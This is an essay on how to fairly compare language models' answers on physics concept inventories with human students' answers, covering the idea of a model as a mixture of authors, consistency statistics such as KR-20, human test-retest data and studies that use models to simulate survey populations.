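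Given how well the most capable systems perform, it is unlikely that models have no account of physics. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports full marks on the theory part of that year's International Physics Olympiad. However, Olympiad problems are written in the language of physicists, and a mixture of belief systems would also do best in that context. The toddler's truck is a different sort of test, and the inventories don't include it.

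The direct experiment would use a base model. Olmo 3 is convenient because its developers have released the model from every stage of post-training. A tester could ask the model from each stage about the ball, the puck and the crate, first in separate contexts and then together in one context. If the mixture explanation is right, the base model's answers should agree much more when the questions share a context, and this difference should shrink from stage to stage as one character becomes dominant.

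Repeated sampling may be the wrong test for an assistant. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that post-trained models can state a distribution correctly and still fail to produce it over repeated calls. It attributes the failure partly to rewards for single answers, under which a model does best by repeating one favourite answer. An assistant that says "no" about the puck 100 times out of 100 may therefore still give a sensible estimate when asked how many people in 100 would say "yes". That estimate describes what the model has learned about people's opinions, and it need not match the mixture weights that produce the model's own answers.

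## Choosing whom to compare the model with: one person or many

People who call a model incoherent are usually comparing it with one person, who would not explain the puck one way today and the opposite way tomorrow. But if the author-mixture explanation is right, a hundred answers from fresh contexts are more like a hundred people answering once each. Whether a model looks consistent therefore depends partly on which humans the tester compares it with, and the right comparison depends on how the tester collected the answers.

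### Three fair pairings

| The model's side | The human side | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| One run, with every question in a single context | One person who takes the whole test once | Whether one set of answers hangs together |
| Many runs | A group whose members each take the test once | How scores and beliefs are spread |
| Many runs that all start from the same description of a person | One person who retakes the test | How steady a single answerer is |

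A run resembles a student's test paper because the model's earlier answers stay in its context, just as a student can look back at earlier answers. Many runs resemble a class's papers only if each run covers the whole test.

Comparing a model with one person who retakes a test is the hardest comparison to make fairly. If the model is a mixture of authors, it can answer a plain question as a different author in each fresh context, so repeated runs are not equivalent to one person's repeated attempts. A fair comparison needs a context that specifies who is answering, for example by including a long list of one person's earlier answers. The person also needs time to forget the first attempt, because a model in a fresh context has no access to its answers from previous runs.

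### What goes wrong in a mismatch

In the worked example, two fresh answers from the model about the puck conflict 49% of the time. Two students picked at random from a class where 58% of the answers are Newtonian also conflict 49% of the time, and we wouldn't call the class incoherent. A single student who switched answers that often would seem badly confused. A tester who concludes from the 49% rate that the model is less coherent than a person is comparing a group with an individual.

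Testers can also mistakenly compare a single run with a class average. ChatGPT's 60% on the Force Concept Inventory in Kortemeyer's study came from one run, so it is comparable with one student's score. If the model mixes the beliefs of many authors, its score can vary widely between runs, so one run is a poor basis for comparing it with a class average.

When each question is asked in its own context, the answers don't form a single run that can be compared with one student's exam. The total score is like the mark on an exam whose pages were written by different students. Contradictions between the pages are not evidence that any of those students was inconsistent.

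Keeping only the model's most common answer, or setting the temperature to zero, gives the model an unfair advantage over the average student. If 60% of its sampled answers to every question are Newtonian, it scores 100%. A class with the same split would also score 100% if it voted, so it is fairer to compare the model with the class's vote than with the average student.

### Two ways to score 60% on ten linked questions

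Bao and Redish's two classes, one divided between pure believers and one in which everyone mixes the beliefs, also show which comparisons are informative. Suppose that a model and a group of students both average 60% Newtonian answers on ten questions that depend on the same belief. The model's runs also form a group, with each complete run as one member. A divided group is 60% pure Newtonians and 40% pure impetus believers. In a muddled group, every member answers each question as a Newtonian with probability 0.6.

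| Measure | Divided group | Muddled group |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60% | 60% |
| Newtonian share on each question | 60% | 60% |
| Two members conflict on the same question | 48% | 48% |
| Two answers by the same member conflict | 0% | 48% |
| Members whose ten answers are all of one kind | 100% | 0.6% |
| Standard deviation of members' total scores | 49 points | 15 points |

If the model is divided, giving only one kind of answer in each run, and the students are muddled, each giving both kinds, a tester who compares averages or individual questions will find perfect agreement and may conclude that the model reproduces the class. Only measures that keep together the answers from each run or student show the difference. Comparing one whole run with one student's paper can be enough, because the run never contains both kinds of answer. Comparing many whole runs with the group also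 shows how many members are of each kind.

Test designers have a standard statistic for this, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20. For k questions, with p the share of right answers to each, the formula is:

KR-20 = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) over the questions / variance of the total scores)

The sum is the variance that the total scores would have if the answers were independent. Here it is 10 × 0.24 = 2.4. In the muddled group the total scores have this variance, so KR-20 is 0. In the divided group the total is either 10 or 0, the variance is 24, and KR-20 is 1. A tester can calculate KR-20 the same way for students and for whole runs.

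A student from a divided class gives the same ten answers when retested, but a new run of a divided model conflicts with the previous run on 48% of questions on average, because it may follow a different author. Retesting would therefore make the model look much less steady than the students, even though each of its runs is as consistent as each student.

A standard deviation across questions can't be compared with one across students. Both groups in the table have a standard deviation of zero across questions because every question has the same Newtonian share, whatever the members are like. On the relativity inventory, Tufino and colleagues list standard deviations of 37 points for GPT-5.2 and 21 for the students, but warn that the first measures variation across questions and the second variation across students.

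A tester could fix this by calculating the standard deviation across questions for the students too, or by collecting whole runs and calculating it for their totals. Answers from separate contexts can't replace whole runs, because combining GPT-5.2's separate answers into complete papers would give totals with a standard deviation of only about 6 points, all of it from random draws.

### People change their answers too

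People also give different answers when someone repeats a question. In *The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory*, Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues (2011) gave the test twice within a week to 100 students at a college in Montreal. The students were starting a course on electricity and magnetism, did not know they would be retested, and had no teaching on mechanics between the tests.

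Total scores were stable. The average went from 46.9% to 48.5%, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89. But 31% of individual answers changed, or more than nine of the 30 questions per student. Students repeated a right answer 82% of the time. They repeated a wrong answer only 57% of the time, switching to the right answer 19% of the time and to a different wrong one 24% of the time. Someone who firmly believes in impetus should choose the impetus distractor again more often than that.

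About 18% of all the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If an author departs from their usual answer 10% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The slip rate invented for the worked example is therefore realistic for someone who answers the same question twice, but it is probably too low for linked questions. A student who always gives the Newtonian answer about the puck and the impetus answer about the crate would give the same answers on a retest despite using two theories, and Halloun and Hestenes found that students commonly mix theories across questions in this way.

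Lasry and colleagues explain their result with the idea that people have many small pieces of knowledge, and that a question activates some of them. A student asked a similar question then has the same probability of choosing each answer, but may choose a different one. This is close to the disconnected-fragments account of language models. Yet KR-20 was 0.90 the first time and 0.81 the second, so the variance of the students' totals was about eight and five times what independent answers would produce. Each student's answers were therefore related to one another, though the cause may have been general ability in physics and not a belief about force.

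Students change their answers less often within a single sitting. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025) describes a test that included the same two-option question twice. Of 449 students, 4% went from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The tests and question formats differ, so the gap between 6% and 18% is only suggestive, but it fits the author mixture's prediction that answers vary less within a shared context than across separate ones. The study speculates that some students deliberately answered both ways to be sure of half the marks.

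Vul and Pashler (2008) found that one person's answers to general-knowledge questions also vary. They asked people for their best guesses on eight questions and then, without warning, for a second, different guess on each. Since the instructions required the guesses to differ, the informative result is that the average of one person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess. This happens when the two guesses contain partly different errors, as if each were drawn from a range of answers that the person finds plausible.

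The best measurement of how consistently people report their opinions comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They asked 1,052 US adults questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The participants' second answers matched their first 79.5% of the time.

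People aren't perfectly coherent either, so calling a model less coherent than people requires measuring how often people are inconsistent on the same kind of test.

Park and colleagues show how to correct for inconsistency in both the person and the model. They had a model predict each participant's answers, and on questions with ordered options, such as degrees of agreement, the correlation between predicted and real answers was 0.64. A model can't match a person's answers much better than the person does when asked again, and the model's predictions also change a little from run to run. A standard correction for both effects, which uses a retest of the participants two weeks later and a repeat run of the model, raised the correlation to 0.74.

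### Using a model as a simulated population

Some researchers use a language model as a stand-in for a whole population. In an early example, *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) assumed that GPT-3's texts come from a combination of many distributions, and that the right context can select among them. This is nearly the same as the author mixture, but with social groups in place of authors. Argyle and colleagues explicitly did not claim that the model can simulate a particular individual.

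"Out of One, Many" gave GPT-3 a short first-person description of each respondent in a large American election survey, with details such as race, age, party and churchgoing, and recorded the probability that GPT-3 gave to a vote for each candidate. GPT-3's average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, against 40.4% among the respondents. For Donald Trump, it was 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. GPT-3's more likely candidate matched the respondent's actual vote in 85% to 89% of cases, but in only 53% to 62% of cases for respondents who leaned towards neither party.

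Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, proposed testing whether a model can simulate a representative sample of participants in an experiment, whereas the classic Turing test requires it to pass for only one person. They made up participants by combining "Mr." or "Ms." with surnames from the US census. In one experiment, a player proposes how to split $10 and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. Pairs of names that made the model more likely to accept a $2 offer usually made it more likely to accept a $3 offer too. The names therefore worked a little like individual people, whose habits carry over from one question to the next.

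The simulated participants were less convincing on questions of fact. When Aher and colleagues asked for quantities such as the melting point of aluminium, most participants simulated by ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave exactly the right number. Older models did not do this, so the researchers suspect that post-training is the cause. A simulated class answering physics questions may therefore contain too few students who hold the impetus belief.

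Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest test of simulated individuals. They gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then had the model and the real person answer new ones. The test covered 19 studies with 164 outcomes, which the researchers had registered beforehand.

The simulated people varied less than the real ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Across participants, the correlation between simulated and real answers averaged only 0.20. Accuracy, measured by how close the two answers were on the response scale, averaged 74.8%, compared with 73.4% when the model got no information about the person and 62.9% for random answers. The simulated answers were also closer to the model's answers without personal information than to the real person's answers. On questions with right answers, the simulated people tended to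 get everything right.

Peng and colleagues suggest a Bayesian reading, in which the model starts with a general prediction of how anybody would answer and the 500 answers change that prediction too little. Under the author mixture, this would mean that the description changes the authors' weights much less than it should.

The current version of the study by Park and colleagues, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, reports more favourable results. When the model was given only demographic facts about a person, it showed the same faults, and the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.70 of the real one. When the model also had the person's survey answers and the transcript of a two-hour interview, this ratio rose to 0.87, and the share of correctly predicted survey answers rose from 60.4% to 72.8%. But in games played for real money, the simulated players still made the profit-maximizing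 choice more often than people did, however much information the model had about them.

Their simulated people were too consistent, which matters for tests with linked questions. The average correlation between pairs of survey answers was 0.12 among the real people, 0.36 among people simulated from demographics, and 0.21 among those simulated from interviews and surveys. Knowing one opinion of a simulated person therefore allowed a better guess at the others than it would for a real person. A simulated physics class might also be too consistent, and the model would then seem more coherent than real students for reasons that have little to do with physics.

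Results also depend on the model and the set-up. Park and colleagues note that an older model, GPT-4o, lost little variation even when given only demographic information. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) repeated a procedure from Argyle and colleagues to test whether the way the simulated sample is set up changes its estimated agreement with human data. Some set-ups predicted people's answers better than other people's data did. The set-ups that did this most often mostly used little or no demographic information, which undermines the reason for describing people to the model. A tester who tries many descriptions and reports only the best match could find agreement that would not hold up on new questions.

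The dispute remains open. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found mixed evidence, with good matches for some outcomes and distorted pictures of some groups in others. It also cites 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which simulated customers ranked the products by how likely people were to buy them about 90% as reliably as real customers' repeat answers did, and a European survey in which adding a country label to the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Both results concern group averages, which the table above shows to be the weakest test of whether the individual members are alike.

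### Why text shares differ from shares of people

A model that perfectly reproduced its training text would still be a poor guide to how common a belief is, because some people write more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of adults teach or study physics, and that each of them writes 37 times as much about pucks on ice as anybody else, so that together they write 43% of the text on the subject. If they give the Newtonian answer 95% of the time and everybody else gives it 30% of the time, the model gives it with probability 0.43 × 0.95 + 0.57 × 0.30 = 0.58. In a survey of adults, the proportion giving that answer would be 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.31.

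Argyle and colleagues proposed a correction for this problem. They keep the model's answers for each kind of person, but replace the model's mix of people with the mix in a representative survey. In the example, this changes 0.58 to 0.31. Acquaye and colleagues also set the mix themselves when they simulated mathematics classes. To resemble the national pattern, they put 25% of the pupils at the lowest level, 35% at the next, 25% above that and 15% at the top.

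The correction works only if the model answers as each kind of person would, and post-training can prevent that. An assistant might give the Newtonian answer 90% of the time even when the prompt describes someone who never studied physics. Reweighting would then produce 90%, although the true share is 31%. Asking the model directly for the share may not work either. Acquaye and colleagues found that models estimated difficulty poorly when asked what percentage of pupils would get a question right.

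People also leave out what they think is obvious. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) cites research which found that texts mention yellow bananas less often than green ones, because everybody knows that bananas are yellow. Similarly, someone who feels that a push wears out has little reason to write it down. Newton's rule is surprising, so teachers explain it at length, and many written statements of the impetus belief may come from teachers correcting it.

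Zotos and colleagues measured how common the options of multiple-choice questions are in large collections of text. For each question, they searched for passages related to all the options together, leaving out the question, and assigned each passage to the option it resembled most. The correct option tended to have more passages than the wrong ones. With Wikipedia as the text, always choosing the most common option gave scores up to 9.0% above random guessing. How common a term was in the text did not reliably match how many people recognised it.

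These findings support the view that text and people differ, and they suggest that a model could gain a few marks from word frequency without understanding the question. But they are little help in estimating the weight of the impetus belief. The questions tested factual knowledge, mainly in biology and medicine, and the researchers avoided questions that need reasoning. Their method also counts passages about a subject, not authors who assert a claim, so a textbook page that refutes impetus would count in favour of impetus.

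### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Unit: decide whether one data point is a single answer, a whole run or a retake, and use the same unit for the humans. Don't compare a total assembled from separate contexts with one student's paper, or a majority vote with an average student.
- Context: if the students saw the whole test at once, ask all the questions in one context, in shuffled order and without comments from a user. To imitate a retake, start every fresh context with the same description of one person.
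- Instructions: give the model and the people the same wording and the same options. If the prompt asks the model to reason step by step or to answer as a particular kind of person, report the results without that instruction too. Settle the prompt before looking at the human data.
- Number of runs: one run is enough to compare with one paper, but a comparison with a class needs many. Fifty whole runs determine the standard deviation of the total scores to within about 10% if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Use a temperature of 1.
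- Human sample: state who the people were, what they had been taught and whether they had a reason to try. First-year physics students represent neither the public nor the people who wrote the training text. Use new questions where possible, because the simulated people in Peng and colleagues' study strongly preferred preselected options in a classic experiment on that habit but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model had read about the classic.
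- What to report: give the average, the full distribution of total scores, the Newtonian share and most common wrong option for each question, and KR-20 for both groups. Say whether each standard deviation is across questions, runs or people. If people retook the test, report how often their answers changed, since that is the human rate to compare with a model that answers repeatedly as one person.
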